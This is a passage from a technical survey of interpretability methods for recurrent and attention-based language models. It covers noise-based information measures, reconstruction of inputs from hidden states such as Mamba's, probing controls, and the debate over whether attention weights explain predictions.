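The uncertainties of the individual words add up to the total uncertainty only if the words are independent once the state is known. Words that start out independent usually become dependent given the state. Suppose a state records the number of heads in two fair coin tosses, and the number is 1. Each toss is uncertain by 1 bit, so the sum is 2 bits, but the total uncertainty is only 1 bit because either toss determines the other.

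They also assume equal noise in all directions. Given the state, the possible embeddings of word $i$ form a round Gaussian cloud centred on the actual embedding $e_i$:

$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \sigma_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is a vector of $K$ independent standard Gaussian numbers, one for each component of the embedding. The entropy of the cloud is $K\log\sigma_i + \tfrac{K}{2}\log(2\pi e)$, so for a fixed $K$ the uncertainty about a word depends only on the standard deviation $\sigma_i$.

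The remaining approximation is a Gaussian link between input and state. Guan and colleagues assume that the plausibility of a set of embeddings $\tilde{e}$ falls off as a Gaussian function of the distance between $s$ and the state it produces, $\Phi(\tilde{e})$. They leave out each embedding's prior probability, which Bayes' rule would include, so a vector that belongs to no word counts as much as the embedding of "the".

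The search then minimises

$$L(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n) = -\sum_i \log\sigma_i + \frac{1}{K\lambda}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\Phi(\tilde{e}) - s\rVert^2}{\sigma_S^2},$$

where $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance of the state, estimated from a sample of inputs. The first term rewards noise, and the second penalises the change it causes in the state. The constant $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them, and so decides what "nearly unchanged" means. It is the stated precision without which, in a deterministic network, the mutual information would say nothing.

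### The linear case

Let the state be a weighted sum of the embeddings, $s = \sum_i w_i e_i$, with one number $w_i$ for each word. The noise then changes the state by $\sum_i w_i\sigma_i z_i$, whose expected squared length is $K\sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2$. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $\sigma_i$ to zero gives

$$-\frac{1}{\sigma_i} + \frac{2w_i^2\sigma_i}{\lambda\sigma_S^2} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_S}{|w_i|}.$$

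The tolerated noise is proportional to $1/|w_i|$. An example in Microsoft's tutorial for the method, *Understand your NLP models*, provides a numerical check. Its five words have weights 10, 20, 5, −20 and −10, and the search returns standard deviations of 0.00315, 0.00157, 0.00634, 0.00157 and 0.00313. Multiplying each standard deviation by the absolute value of its weight gives between 0.0313 and 0.0317. Another run of the same example, in the instructions that accompany the code for *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, gives a wider range, from 0.031 to 0.036. The results vary somewhat because the search draws random noise.

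In a recurrent state that weights the word $k$ steps back by $0.9^k$, the embedding of a word ten steps back can take $1/0.9^{10}$, or about 2.9, times as much noise as the latest word's embedding for the same change in the state. This factor is the state's derivative with respect to the latest embedding divided by its derivative with respect to the older one.

The noise measure is meant to approximate how uncertain each input remains once the state is known. For the one-unit network with $a = 0.9$ and Gaussian inputs, that uncertainty is known exactly. Given the state, the standard deviation is 0.90 for the latest input and 0.99 for the one ten steps back, a ratio of 1.1. The noise measure gives a ratio of 2.9 because it adds independent noise around the actual sentence, which can't represent cases where a change in one input is offset by changes in others, leaving the state the same.

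The logarithms of $\sigma_i$ can't be read as bits of information about words. With 64-component embeddings, a factor of 2.9 in $\sigma_i$ changes the entropy by 97 bits, while the identity of a word from a vocabulary of 10,921 carries at most 13.4 bits. It is safer to read the measure as a scale of sensitivity.

When each word enters through a matrix $G_i$ instead of a single weight, the same calculation gives

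$$\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{K\lambda}{2}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_S}{\lVert G_i\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert G_i\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of the matrix. So in a linear network the measure carries the same information as the overall size of the state gradient, and less than the whole matrix, which also shows the directions. Suppose a state copies all 256 components of one word's embedding and only one component of another's. It has lost 255 components of the second word entirely, yet that word tolerates only 16 times as much noise as the first.

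In the linear case, this measure also has the gradient's main fault. In the state that stores coin tosses as binary digits, the toss at delay 7 tolerates 128 times as much noise as the newest one, although the state retains both completely.

### What noise can find that a gradient misses

In a non-linear network the formula still holds for very small noise, with $G_i$ as the gradient at that sentence. The two measures can differ only when the noise is large enough to reach regions where the gradient is different.

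The noise measure can detect a stored bit that the gradient misses. Ten steps after an input of 3 switches the tanh unit that stores one bit, the derivative is only about $10^{-8}$. Suppose "nearly unchanged" means a mean squared change of at most 1% of the state's variance, with the two resting points equally common. The input can then take noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.39, whereas the limit estimated from the derivative is about ten million. At 0.39, one draw in 400 pulls the input below the threshold of 1.915, and the unit doesn't switch.

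Squaring the change also keeps positive and negative changes from cancelling, as they can in Verwimp and colleagues' signed averages. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) argues that an average over neighbouring inputs is more meaningful than the derivative at a single point, because derivatives may fluctuate sharply over tiny distances.

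The hidden units of an LSTM stay between −1 and 1, so the penalty for changing the state is bounded, while $-\log\sigma_i$ keeps falling as the noise grows. The loss is therefore lowest when every word has infinite noise, and any finite answer is a local minimum or the result of a limit on the search. Microsoft asks users to set a noise scale by hand and recommends ten times the standard deviation of the embeddings.

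### Experiments on reversal and sentiment

Only one of Guan and colleagues' experiments follows a recurrent state from step to step. They trained a two-layer LSTM with attention to reverse random sequences of the letters a, b, c and d, and it reached 81.21% accuracy on test data. They then mapped the tolerated noise for the last hidden layer at each step of one example. At one step, the network has just produced c and b and should produce a next. The state at that step mainly reflects those two outputs and the letters a, b and c in the original input. Guan and colleagues suggest that attention uses the recent outputs as a query to find the matching place in the input, and that comparing the two shows which letter comes next.

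This is a plausible account of how the network reverses a sequence. We can't infer from it how long the recurrence alone would have kept the letters, because the network can also use attention to retrieve them from earlier states. Guan and colleagues judged by eye that gradients and an older perturbation method showed the same pattern less clearly.

The next test used SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The network had four bidirectional LSTM layers with 768 units in each direction. For each layer, they joined the states at all positions into one long vector and measured how much noise they could add to each word's embedding before that vector changed. The amount of information about the words fell with each layer, while the gradient maps showed no consistent order across layers.

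The fall across layers is consistent with the data processing inequality, because each layer reads only the joined states of the layer below and so can't contain more information about the sentence than they do. However, the map shows only one sentence. The joined vector also includes a separate state for every word, so the result shows how information changes with depth, not how much a fixed-size state keeps as the delay grows.

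A similar map compared versions of a three-layer Transformer trained with different penalties on large weights. With the strongest penalty, only "rare" remained in the last layer of the example. Halving the penalty brought back "charm", but "memorable" was still missing. Guan and colleagues propose using such maps to choose training settings, but that choice should be based on more than one sentence.

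### Four architectures compared

Guan and colleagues also trained BERT, a Transformer, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which detects short runs of words. They used three tasks: SST-2, CoLA (judging whether a sentence is linguistically acceptable) and QQP (judging whether two questions mean the same thing). The CoLA score is a correlation, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers.

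| Model | SST-2, accuracy | CoLA, correlation | QQP, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.2% | 0.611 | 91.3% |
| Transformer | 82.5% | 0.156 | 76.4% |
| LSTM | 84.9% | 0.130 | 86.6% |
| CNN | 82.0% | 0.099 | 81.0% |

These scores cover whole datasets, but the explanations for them rest on much less data. The broadest evidence is a count of the words that each model used most in 100 sampled SST-2 sentences. BERT relied on words such as "film", "little" and "comedy", while the other three usually relied on "and", "the" and "a". The rest of the evidence comes from individual sentences. In one, about a "rare bird" with "more than enough charm", the LSTM gradually narrowed to the first part of the sentence and lost "memorable", an important word near the end. BERT dropped "to" and "it" in its early layers and kept both "charm" and "memorable".

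Guan and colleagues conclude from such cases that LSTMs and CNNs tend to use consecutive words, and that a recurrent structure makes it hard to filter out single noisy words. They suggest this may explain the LSTM's weaker results. But the LSTM beat the Transformer, which has no such constraint, on two of the three tasks. BERT's advantage is weak evidence about architecture, because only BERT had been pretrained on a large body of text.

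They went on to ask which attributes of a word survive, using "unhappiness" in the phrase "domestic tension and unhappiness". For an attribute such as negative emotion, they compared the log probability of the word itself, given the state, with the average for all words $c$ that share the attribute. If one puts in the Gaussian cloud from the derivation, the difference is

$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\lVert e_c - e_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma_i^2}.$$

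The numerator depends only on distances in the embedding table, so it is the same at every layer. A layer can change only $\sigma_i$, which scales the figures for all attributes by the same factor. By the formula, a fall in $r$ from one layer to the next means only that the word tolerates more noise in the later layer. Guan and colleagues found such a fall and took it to mean that later layers rely more on the concept than on the specific word.

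Their last experiment tracked the measure during training. In the LSTM, information about the input first rose and then fell. They interpret this as the network first passing on as much as it can and later discarding what it doesn't need. The measure was more stable in BERT, with some change in the last layers, as one might expect of a model that was already mostly trained. They don't state how many sentences the curves average, and Lorenzen and colleagues point out that such phases depend on the activation function and the estimator.

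### Are the figures comparable across layers and models?

Guan and colleagues present comparability as the measure's chief advantage. They object that, with gradients, one layer can stand out merely because its weights are large. They base their claim of comparability on a proof by Kinney and Atwal (2013), in *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient*, that mutual information satisfies a form of equitability, the requirement that a measure of dependence not favour relationships of a particular shape.

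The proof is about mutual information, though, and the experiments measure tolerated noise. Re-encoding a state reversibly never changes its mutual information with the input, but it can change distances between states. Suppose one layer holds the values of two words as $(x_1, x_2)$, with equal variances, and the next holds $(10x_1, x_2)$. No information is lost, but the total variance of the state rises from 2 units to 101, so after division by $\sigma_S^2$ the second word tolerates 7.1 times as much noise as before. By this measure, the second layer would seem to have discarded much of the information about that word.

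The scale of the embeddings also matters, as it did for state gradients. Doubling the embeddings and halving the matrices that read them doubles each $\sigma_i$ without changing the states. With 256 components, the entropy that counts as discarded rises by 256 bits per word. $H(X)$ rises by the same amount, so the difference between the two would not change, but a map of $\sigma_i$ leaves $H(X)$ out. Comparisons between layers or time steps in one model are unaffected. The scale does affect comparisons between models that learned their own embeddings, and possibly the training curves, since embeddings can grow during training. Dividing $\sigma_i$ by the standard deviation of the model's embeddings would remove the effect of a uniform change in scale. *MASE* (2025), a more recent method for explaining text classifiers, takes a related step by normalising word vectors before adding noise, to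 balance their different effects.

*Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) tracked the effect of small word substitutions through the layers for 500 inputs, and found that it mostly grew with depth, except in the last layer. A larger effect doesn't always mean more information, because a deeper layer can't contain more information about the input than the layers it receives that information from. Comparisons of the effect therefore also need to account for the scale of the states.

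Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks*, refined the normalisation for image classifiers. They measured the mean squared change in each layer's state when every pixel receives the same small amount of noise, then adjusted $\lambda$ separately for each layer until the learned noise caused a change 1.5 times as large. To test this, they divided the weights of one layer by four and multiplied those of the next by four, which left the network's output unchanged. This rescaling changed the size of the gradient maps but not of their own maps.

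Passing this test is a result of the normalisation. A gradient divided by the same quantity would pass it too. And the normalisation has a price, which the linear case makes visible. Let $g_i$ be the size of the gradient for input $i$ and $g_{\text{rms}}$ its root mean square over all inputs. The tolerated noise is then

$$\sigma_i = \text{constant}\cdot\frac{g_{\text{rms}}}{g_i},$$

with the same constant for every layer. A layer's overall sensitivity cancels out, and the average of $\log\sigma_i$ depends only on how unevenly the layer responds to its inputs. A layer that adds up a thousand pixels responds to all of them equally, so it gets the lowest possible score for discarded information, although nobody could recover a thousand pixels from one sum. Ma and colleagues use such a sum themselves as an example of inputs that all contribute to a state but can't be reconstructed from it, and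 they therefore pair the noise measure with one based on reconstruction.

*Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (2020) replaces $\lambda$ with a fixed limit on the squared change in the state. This makes "nearly unchanged" explicit, but the same limit is strict for a layer with large activations and loose for one with small activations. The later version of Ma and colleagues' paper, *Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding* (2022), again claims to allow fair comparison between layers of different networks. The evidence supports this for changes in a layer's overall scale. Unlike mutual information, however, the measure can still change under other transformations that leave the information intact.

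### Relations between words

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) built the measure into an interactive tool called DeepNLPVis, which they describe in *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification*. The tool estimates how much of each word a state contains, as Guan and colleagues did, and also how words combine.

For each word's state at a given layer, the tool estimates how much information the state holds about every word in the sentence. These estimates form the word's context vector. In the first layer, the state for "good" holds little information about any other word. If "good" and "movie" then absorb information from each other, their vectors become similar. The tool groups neighbouring words with similar vectors into phrases. For words that aren't neighbours, it estimates how much one word's state at one layer contributes to another's at the next. In one example, "good"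 turns from positive to negative at layer 6, where it takes in information from a distant "n't".

To decide which class a word favours, the tool adds noise to the word's state and averages the change in the prediction score. A fall means the word supported the class. This step is doubtful in theory because the sign of the average depends entirely on the curvature of the score. If the score is linear in the state, increases and decreases cancel and the average is zero for every word. In practice, the signs were often sensible for BERT on SST-2, with "laughs" as positive and "absurd" as negative.

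The evidence for the tool is case studies by two specialists. One of them noticed that BERT treated "dvd" as negative, and found the word in 39 negative training sentences and 14 positive ones. He removed it and another skewed word, corrected two contradictory labels and retrained BERT, which then correctly classified eight examples it had previously misclassified. He also inserted an extra trainable module into the last four layers, which raised test accuracy from 93.23% to 93.92%.

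Another study compared BERT with a four-layer bidirectional LSTM that took its input from ELMo. The LSTM correctly classified 98.28% of training sentences and 88.53% of test sentences. In a review beginning "if this sappy script was the best", BERT's state for "was the best" was positive at layer 6 and became negative at layer 7, when information from "if" reached it. The LSTM also judged the review correctly, but information moved mostly over short distances between its states, and its answer depended largely on strongly negative words such as "reject" and "bad".

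## Reconstructing the input from the state

Gradients and tolerated noise measure how strongly a state responds to its input, but not whether the input can be recovered from the state. Researchers test this directly by trying to reconstruct the input.

Researchers freeze the recurrent network's weights, run the network on many texts and save its hidden state at the end of each one. They then train a second network, the decoder, to reconstruct each text from its saved state. They score the decoder on texts left out of its training, because a large decoder can memorise its training examples and reproduce them even from states that contain only noise.

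If the decoder reconstructs new texts more accurately with the state than it could without it, the state contains information about those texts. The comparison is necessary because much of language is predictable, so a decoder can get some of a text right by guessing. For example, any fluent English paragraph will contain "the" about as often as the original did. If the decoder does no better with the state, the state may still contain information that a different decoder, or the same one with more training, could recover.

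### Early tests on sentence vectors

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, trained LSTM auto-encoders on a million Wikipedia sentences. In an auto-encoder, an encoder reads a sentence and ends in a single state, and a decoder reproduces the sentence from that state. Adi and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the encoders' final states. One classifier had to decide from a state and a word's embedding whether the word was in the sentence. Another received the state and the embeddings of two words from the sentence and had to decide which came first. A third had to place the sentence in one of eight length ranges.

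Guessing would give 50% accuracy on word content and word order, and about 20% on sentence length. With states of 1,000 components, the word-order classifier was right 91% of the time. Accuracy on length was between 82% and 87% for all but the smallest states. Accuracy on word content fell roughly linearly as sentences got longer. The word-content classifier reached 79.7% on a related network trained to predict neighbouring sentences instead of reproducing its input.

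The word-order score needs a correction for what a classifier can guess from the words alone. An average of word vectors contains no information about order, but a classifier given this average and two words from the sentence still identified which word came first 70% of the time, because some words usually come before others. When Adi and colleagues removed the average and left only the two words, accuracy fell by just 3 points. Accuracy fell much further when they removed the LSTM's state, so that state contained information about order.

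Adi and colleagues also shuffled the words of each sentence before encoding it. The classifiers did about as well on the LSTM's states as before, but the original decoder's BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences its output shares with the original, dropped from 32.5 to 8.2. The states apparently still held the words and much of their order, but the decoder could not write them out because they no longer formed normal English. Widening the state from 750 to 1,000 components raised BLEU but lowered accuracy on word content. They suspect that the larger decoder had become so good at predicting language that the encoder could store less. A decoder that writes fluent text is therefore a doubtful way to measure what a state contains, especially when the text is unusual.

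### Reconstructing passages from Mamba

Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, used such a decoder to recover whole passages. Their encoders were frozen, pretrained Mamba models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters. After an encoder processed a passage, they copied every layer's final recurrent state, and the recent inputs each layer keeps for its short convolution, into a second Mamba model. This second model, the decoder, started as a copy of the encoder and was trained to reproduce the passage from the copied information. They trained a separate decoder for each of seven passage lengths, from 4 to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), on text from the Pile, the collection used to train Mamba.

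They used two scores. ROUGE F1 measures the overlap between the passage and its reconstruction, and counts both missing and superfluous tokens as errors. The omission rate applies to a single token $t$:

$$\text{omission rate}(t) = 1 - \frac{f_{\text{rec}}(t)}{f_{\text{in}}(t)}$$

Here $f_{\text{in}}(t)$ is how often the token $t$ occurs in the original texts, and $f_{\text{rec}}(t)$ is how often it occurs in the reconstructions. If "42" occurs four times in the originals and three times in the reconstructions, its omission rate is 25%.

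The smallest model's ROUGE score was 98.6 out of 100 for passages of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 and 66.6 for 256. Larger models did better on long passages, although the model with 790 million parameters beat the one with 1.4 billion at 64 and 256 tokens.

Lack of space can't explain the errors. The smallest model has 24 layers with 1,536 × 16 recurrent numbers each, or about 590,000 in total, while 256 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 carry at most 4,000 bits. Either the trained update rule discards information that would fit, or the decoder can't read all of it. The amount of training may also contribute, since the same corpus yields about 70 million passages of 4 tokens but only 1.1 million of 256.

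The losses were uneven. The table shows the smallest model's scores at 256 tokens.

| Text | ROUGE F1 |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 69.7 |
| Tweets in Standard American English | 65.3 |
| The matching tweets in African American Vernacular English | 59.7 |
| Maths problems | 41.6 |
| Random number tokens | 0.5 |

At 4 tokens, the scores for the two dialects differed by 0.1 points, and maths problems scored 99.9. The decoder can therefore write both dialects and mathematical notation when the passage is short.

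In newspaper text, numbers had the highest omission rate of any part of speech, at 50.8% for the smallest model and 22.7% for the largest. Among names, those of organisations were omitted most often, at 35.8% and 12.3%. Single letters, which often serve as variables in mathematics, were also among the most omitted tokens. When the decoder got a number wrong, its output was rarely close to the original. The original was typically two or three characters long, and correcting the output typically took two changes.

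Another test used one random token repeated between 4 and 256 times. The decoder wrote the right token in more than 90% of cases, but for more than 4 repetitions it usually kept writing until it reached the 300-token limit. The state may store the token but not the number of repetitions. Alternatively, the state may store both and the decoder may have failed to use the number, because language models that have begun to repeat a token tend to continue.

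The evidence on how a token's position affects its reconstruction is contradictory. Hossain and colleagues write that the decoder omitted tokens from the beginning of a passage up to six times as often as tokens from the end, which would agree with Wang and colleagues' finding that the influence of early tokens fades in Mamba. But in the caption of the accompanying figure, Hossain and colleagues report more errors at later positions. Even a correct count of errors by position would be hard to interpret, because the decoder generates text from left to right and one early mistake can cause errors in everything after it.

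### Rare tokens and lucky guesses

Hossain and colleagues suggest that Mamba forgets tokens that were rare in its training data. In a sample of 178 million tokens from the Pile, each distinct determiner (such as "the" or "a") occurred about 16,000 times on average, each distinct noun 30 times and each distinct number 14 times. Determiners had the lowest omission rate and numbers the highest. Passages that the model predicted less well also lost more tokens.

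The decoder's learned word probabilities could produce much of this pattern. Suppose a state has lost everything about a passage except its length and general subject. The decoder, a language model trained on the same collection, can still write a fluent passage of the right length. That passage contains about as many instances of "the" as the original, so the omission rate for "the" is close to zero, but it almost certainly doesn't contain "4,713". By this measure the state would seem to retain determiners and lose numbers, although it has lost both. The omission rate is especially prone to this error because it compares total counts and ignores each token's position.

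If the smallest model's decoder leaves out half of the numbers, either the state doesn't contain them or the decoder can't extract them. Guessing can't create this loss, but it can hide similar losses among common words, so a uniform loss of information would look selective.

A way to correct for guessing comes from Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They froze a language model and searched, separately for each text, for one input vector that would make the model reproduce that text. To find out how much of the result came from the vector, they measured the model's total surprise at the text with and without it:

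$$\text{information gain} = H_{\text{without vector}} - H_{\text{with vector}}$$

A Llama model with 8 billion parameters could reconstruct up to 1,568 tokens of book text almost perfectly from a single vector, but only 792 tokens of random words. The average information gain was nearly the same, at about 4,870 bits for books and 4,540 for random words. The vector supplied a similar amount of information in both cases, and the model's knowledge of English supplied the rest.

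These vectors were found by a search, so their capacity doesn't measure what Mamba retains when it reads normally. The subtraction would still work for Mamba. It would involve running the decoder once with the right state and once with the state from an unrelated passage, then comparing the gain for numbers, names and determiners. Hossain and colleagues report no such comparison.

The result also suggests a third explanation for the link with surprise. An unpredictable passage contains more bits per token. If a state can hold only a limited number of readable bits, it will hold fewer tokens of an unpredictable passage than of a predictable one, even if it stores rare and common tokens the same way.

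Rarity doesn't explain some omissions well. In the largest Mamba model, punctuation had the second-highest omission rate of any part of speech, although each distinct mark occurred 584 times in the sample, far more often than the average noun. The model's most omitted tokens included "What", "Suppose" and "List", which are ordinary words that often begin maths exercises. The kind of passage therefore seems to matter as well as the token.

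Numbers may also be hard to keep apart because their embeddings are similar. Wilkerson (2023), in *Return of the RNN*, trained a simple recurrent network to turn sentences of up to 60 words into a vector of 10,000 numbers and back. It recovered 97% of the words in new sentences and reproduced 68% of the sentences exactly. But it had trouble telling one digit, month or day of the week from another, which Wilkerson attributes to their similar word vectors. Rarity is unlikely to explain the errors on days of the week, since those words are common. If numbers lie close together in Mamba's embedding table too, a small error in the state or the decoder would be enough to replace one with another.

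Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder may have caused some omissions. They argue that this can't undermine their main findings, because their method reproduced earlier results on passage length, model size and position. That agreement supports the effect of length, but not the differences between kinds of token, which the earlier work hadn't measured. The 0.5 for random numbers doesn't support those differences either, since the decoder had learned only from natural text and had probably never seen such a sequence. A better test would be to train a decoder on random numbers and then compare common numbers with rare ones. If the rare ones were still recovered less well, the rarity explanation would be much better supported. Hossain and colleagues couldn't check the frequency explanation for dialects, because they had no tool to label dialects in the training data.

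Comparing models of different sizes raises a similar problem, because both halves of each auto-encoder come from the same pretrained model, so a larger encoder always has a larger decoder. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a follow-up to Kuratov and colleagues' work, found that the amount of text a frozen model can recover from one vector increases with the model's depth and width. Some of the improvement between the smallest and largest Mamba models may therefore come from the larger decoder rather than from more information in the state.

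### What remains when full reconstruction fails

A state may contain a particular fact even if it isn't enough to reproduce every input token. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, examined hybrid language models, which combine recurrent and attention layers. They used conversations that began with invented private facts about a person and instructions on how the model should respond. Simple classifiers given less than 0.2% of the recurrent state predicted these facts and instructions well above chance for people whose conversations were not used to train the classifiers.

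Some of this information remained after the conversation changed subject. After 24 further turns of public conversation, a classifier still identified one private fact, out of four possibilities, 42% of the time. On control conversations with the same public turns but a different private fact, its accuracy was 21%, about what guessing would give. The trace is faint, since 42% accuracy with four equally likely answers guarantees only about 0.1 of the possible 2 bits. Still, the conversations were about 950 tokens long, nearly four times the length at which the smallest Mamba decoder was losing a third of the text.

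Fu and colleagues also estimated the age of invented authors from the state the model reached after reading their comments. The average error was 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for guessing the same age every time. This is a different kind of retention, because clues to age may be spread over the whole text and the state needs to keep only their combined effect.

The models used the information in their recurrent states. When Fu and colleagues replaced one conversation's recurrent state with another's, the model's next decision shifted toward the other conversation's instructions in all 384 pairs they tried.

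These results are strong evidence that the recurrent state contains information about earlier text, but weaker evidence that recurrence alone preserved it. In a hybrid model, attention layers can pass information from the beginning of the conversation to the recurrent layers above them at each new step, so the state may have received the private fact repeatedly. Repeating the 24-turn test on a purely recurrent model would show whether recurrence alone can preserve the fact.

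### Controls from image networks

Spiridonov and colleagues studied image networks, but their controls would apply to recurrent ones with little change. They measured how much of a single layer's input they could recover from its output. Because a convolutional layer applies its filters to one small patch at a time, they reconstructed patches instead of whole images, and they scored the reconstructions by $R^2$ on new images. They compared layers whose filters covered more than one pixel. In seven of nine networks, the decoder recovered almost all of the patches' variance at the first such layer but only 10% to 40% at the last.

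Averaged over layers, trained weights preserved less information than random weights in 10 of 13 models, but the differences ranged only from −0.10 to +0.04, so most of the loss was due to the architecture rather than training. The number of independent directions in which the patches varied, relative to the layer's number of outputs, predicted the loss better than whether the weights were trained.

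They also copied individual properties of the trained weights onto random ones. Matching each random unit's firing rate to that of its trained counterpart lowered recoverability in all 13 models. Giving the random layer the directions that the trained weights respond to raised recoverability in 11. A small overall difference between trained and random layers can therefore hide larger effects that cancel each other.

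A second control trains the encoder and decoder together only to reconstruct the input. In nearly every layer, this encoder preserved more of the input than either the trained encoder or the random one. The gap shows how much more a layer of the same width could have kept.

The third control is the series of wider decoders. To check these decoders, Spiridonov and colleagues also trained them on shuffled pairs, in which each output belonged to the wrong patch. A decoder trained on such pairs has nothing to learn and should score about 0 on new data, but the widest ones averaged 0.12. Small differences in score between large decoders are therefore weak evidence.

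Even a perfect decoder's score would not measure mutual information. Spiridonov and colleagues calculated the information exactly for four layers of one network, using a Gaussian model of the patches. In the three layers after the first, the trained filters carried less information than random ones, yet in two of them the trained filters allowed better reconstruction at low noise. $R^2$ gives most weight to the directions in which patches vary most, while mutual information also counts directions in which they vary little. ROUGE is similarly biased toward whatever makes up most of a text.

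### Which controls the recurrent studies used

The words in a sentence can be easier to recover from an untrained LSTM than from a trained one. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, used a classifier to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained from the final state of a bidirectional LSTM. The classifier was right 43.8% of the time when the LSTM was untrained, but only 23.3% of the time when it had been trained as an auto-encoder, to reproduce its input sentences. When they used the highest value of each unit over the whole sentence instead of the final state, the figures were 88.8% and 17.5%.

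An encoder that has learned to pass on whole sentences should hold more information about their words than an untrained one. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the auto-encoder stored the words in a complex form that its own decoder could use but their classifier could not. If so, the 17.5% result is a clear example of a classifier failing to find information that is present.

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found the same reversal for individual time steps. They trained classifiers to identify a nearby word from a single hidden state, and the classifiers did better with untrained LSTMs than with any LSTM trained on translation, language modelling or reconstruction. The first layer was better for identifying immediate neighbours and the second for more distant words, which fits the idea that each added layer gives information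 another route forward in time. For parts of speech, however, the best trained models beat the untrained ones. Training seems to have made grammatical information easier to extract from the hidden state, while making neighbouring words harder to identify.

The table shows which of the three controls each study of recurrent states reported.

| Study | Random-weight encoder | Encoder trained to reconstruct | Decoders of several sizes |
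|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Conneau and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Two |
| Zhang and Bowman | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hossain and colleagues | No | No | Only along with the encoder |
| Fu and colleagues | No | No | No |

The table leaves out two studies' checks for guessing. Adi and colleagues withheld the sentence vector, and Fu and colleagues changed the private fact. In *Putting words in context*, Aina, Gulordava and Boleda (2019) checked for guessing by reconstructing a word's embedding from LSTM states that had read the rest of the sentence but not the word itself. The cosine between the reconstruction and the true embedding was still 0.25 to 0.29, so a score in that range doesn't show that a state retains information about the word.

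The gaps matter most for the Mamba study, because Hossain and colleagues attribute their results to pretraining rather than to limits of the architecture. Only a test on an untrained Mamba model could separate the two explanations. If its states lost numbers as often as the pretrained model's, the cause would be the architecture, the text or the decoder. Training an encoder together with its decoder would show how many of the 256 tokens a state of that size can hold under Mamba's update rule. If a larger decoder recovered many of the missing numbers from the smallest model's states, that would show the states still contained them.

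## Whether a hidden state still identifies its own word, and the dispute over attention

The final state of the smallest Mamba model had to represent up to 256 tokens at once. An easier test, at delay 0, is whether a hidden state still identifies the single word the network has just read. A popular method of explaining a classifier's decisions assumes that it does.

### What an attention weight applies to

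The usual classifier in this debate reads a text with a bidirectional LSTM and keeps the state $h_t$ at every word. An attention module gives each state a score, converts the scores into positive weights $\alpha_t$ that add up to 1, and averages the states with those weights. A linear layer turns the average into a probability, for example that a film review is positive:

$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad P(\text{positive}) = \sigma(w^{\top}s + b)$$

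Dot-product attention scores each hidden state by taking its dot product with a trained vector. Additive attention first passes the state through a small tanh layer. The resulting weights apply to states, and in a bidirectional network every state depends on the whole text. A large weight therefore doesn't show that the word at that position decided the prediction, though researchers often read heat maps of the weights that way.

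Because the weights add up to 1, the number inside $\sigma$ is itself a weighted average:

$$w^{\top}s + b = \sum_t \alpha_t u_t, \qquad u_t = w^{\top}h_t + b$$

Here $u_t$ is the output the classifier would give if all the attention weight were on state $t$. Reading the heat map as word importance assumes that these single-state outputs differ and that each depends mainly on its own word.

Suppose a text has three words, and their hidden states, each classified alone, score 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. Any choice of attention weights then gives a probability between 0.87 and 0.89, so the weights don't explain the prediction. If the scores are 6, 0 and 0, a weight of 0.9 on the first state gives a probability of 0.995, and a weight of 0.05 gives 0.57. Here the weights matter a lot, but the heat map highlights the right word only if the first state's score of 6 comes from the first word.

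### Weights that change without changing the decision

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions faithfully, meaning that they reflect how the model works. They expected the weights to agree with other measures of importance and expected different weights to produce different predictions.

For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by the size of the gradient, and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The average τ between the attention and gradient rankings was about 0.4 on SST, the film-review sentences, but only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey. When they replaced the LSTM with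 a layer that processes each word separately, τ rose to 0.69 on SST and about 0.65 on the newsgroup posts.

This contrast is the paper's best evidence about hidden states. In the word-by-word network, a state can contain only its own word. Jain and Wallace suspected that the trouble with the LSTM was that its states are "influenced (potentially) by all words".

One weakness of Kendall's τ is that it counts the order of unimportant words as much as the order of important ones. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) illustrates this with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". Two methods give "great" a score of at least 0.8 and every other word at most 0.06, but they put the other six words in opposite orders. Kendall's τ is therefore −0.43, while the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 0.99. Jain and Wallace acknowledged the problem, but argued that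 noise from unimportant words should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leaving words out, which was generally much higher.

For the second test, they kept the states fixed and shuffled the attention weights 100 times. The output often barely changed, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. They also searched, one text at a time, for weights as different as possible from the original ones that changed the output by at most 0.01. In one negative review, the trained model attended mostly to "waste". An alternative set of weights focused on "was" and gave the same probability of a positive review, 0.01. The clearest exception was detecting diabetes from hospital records, where a few words are enough to decide the label and shuffling the weights of a positive case changed the prediction a lot.

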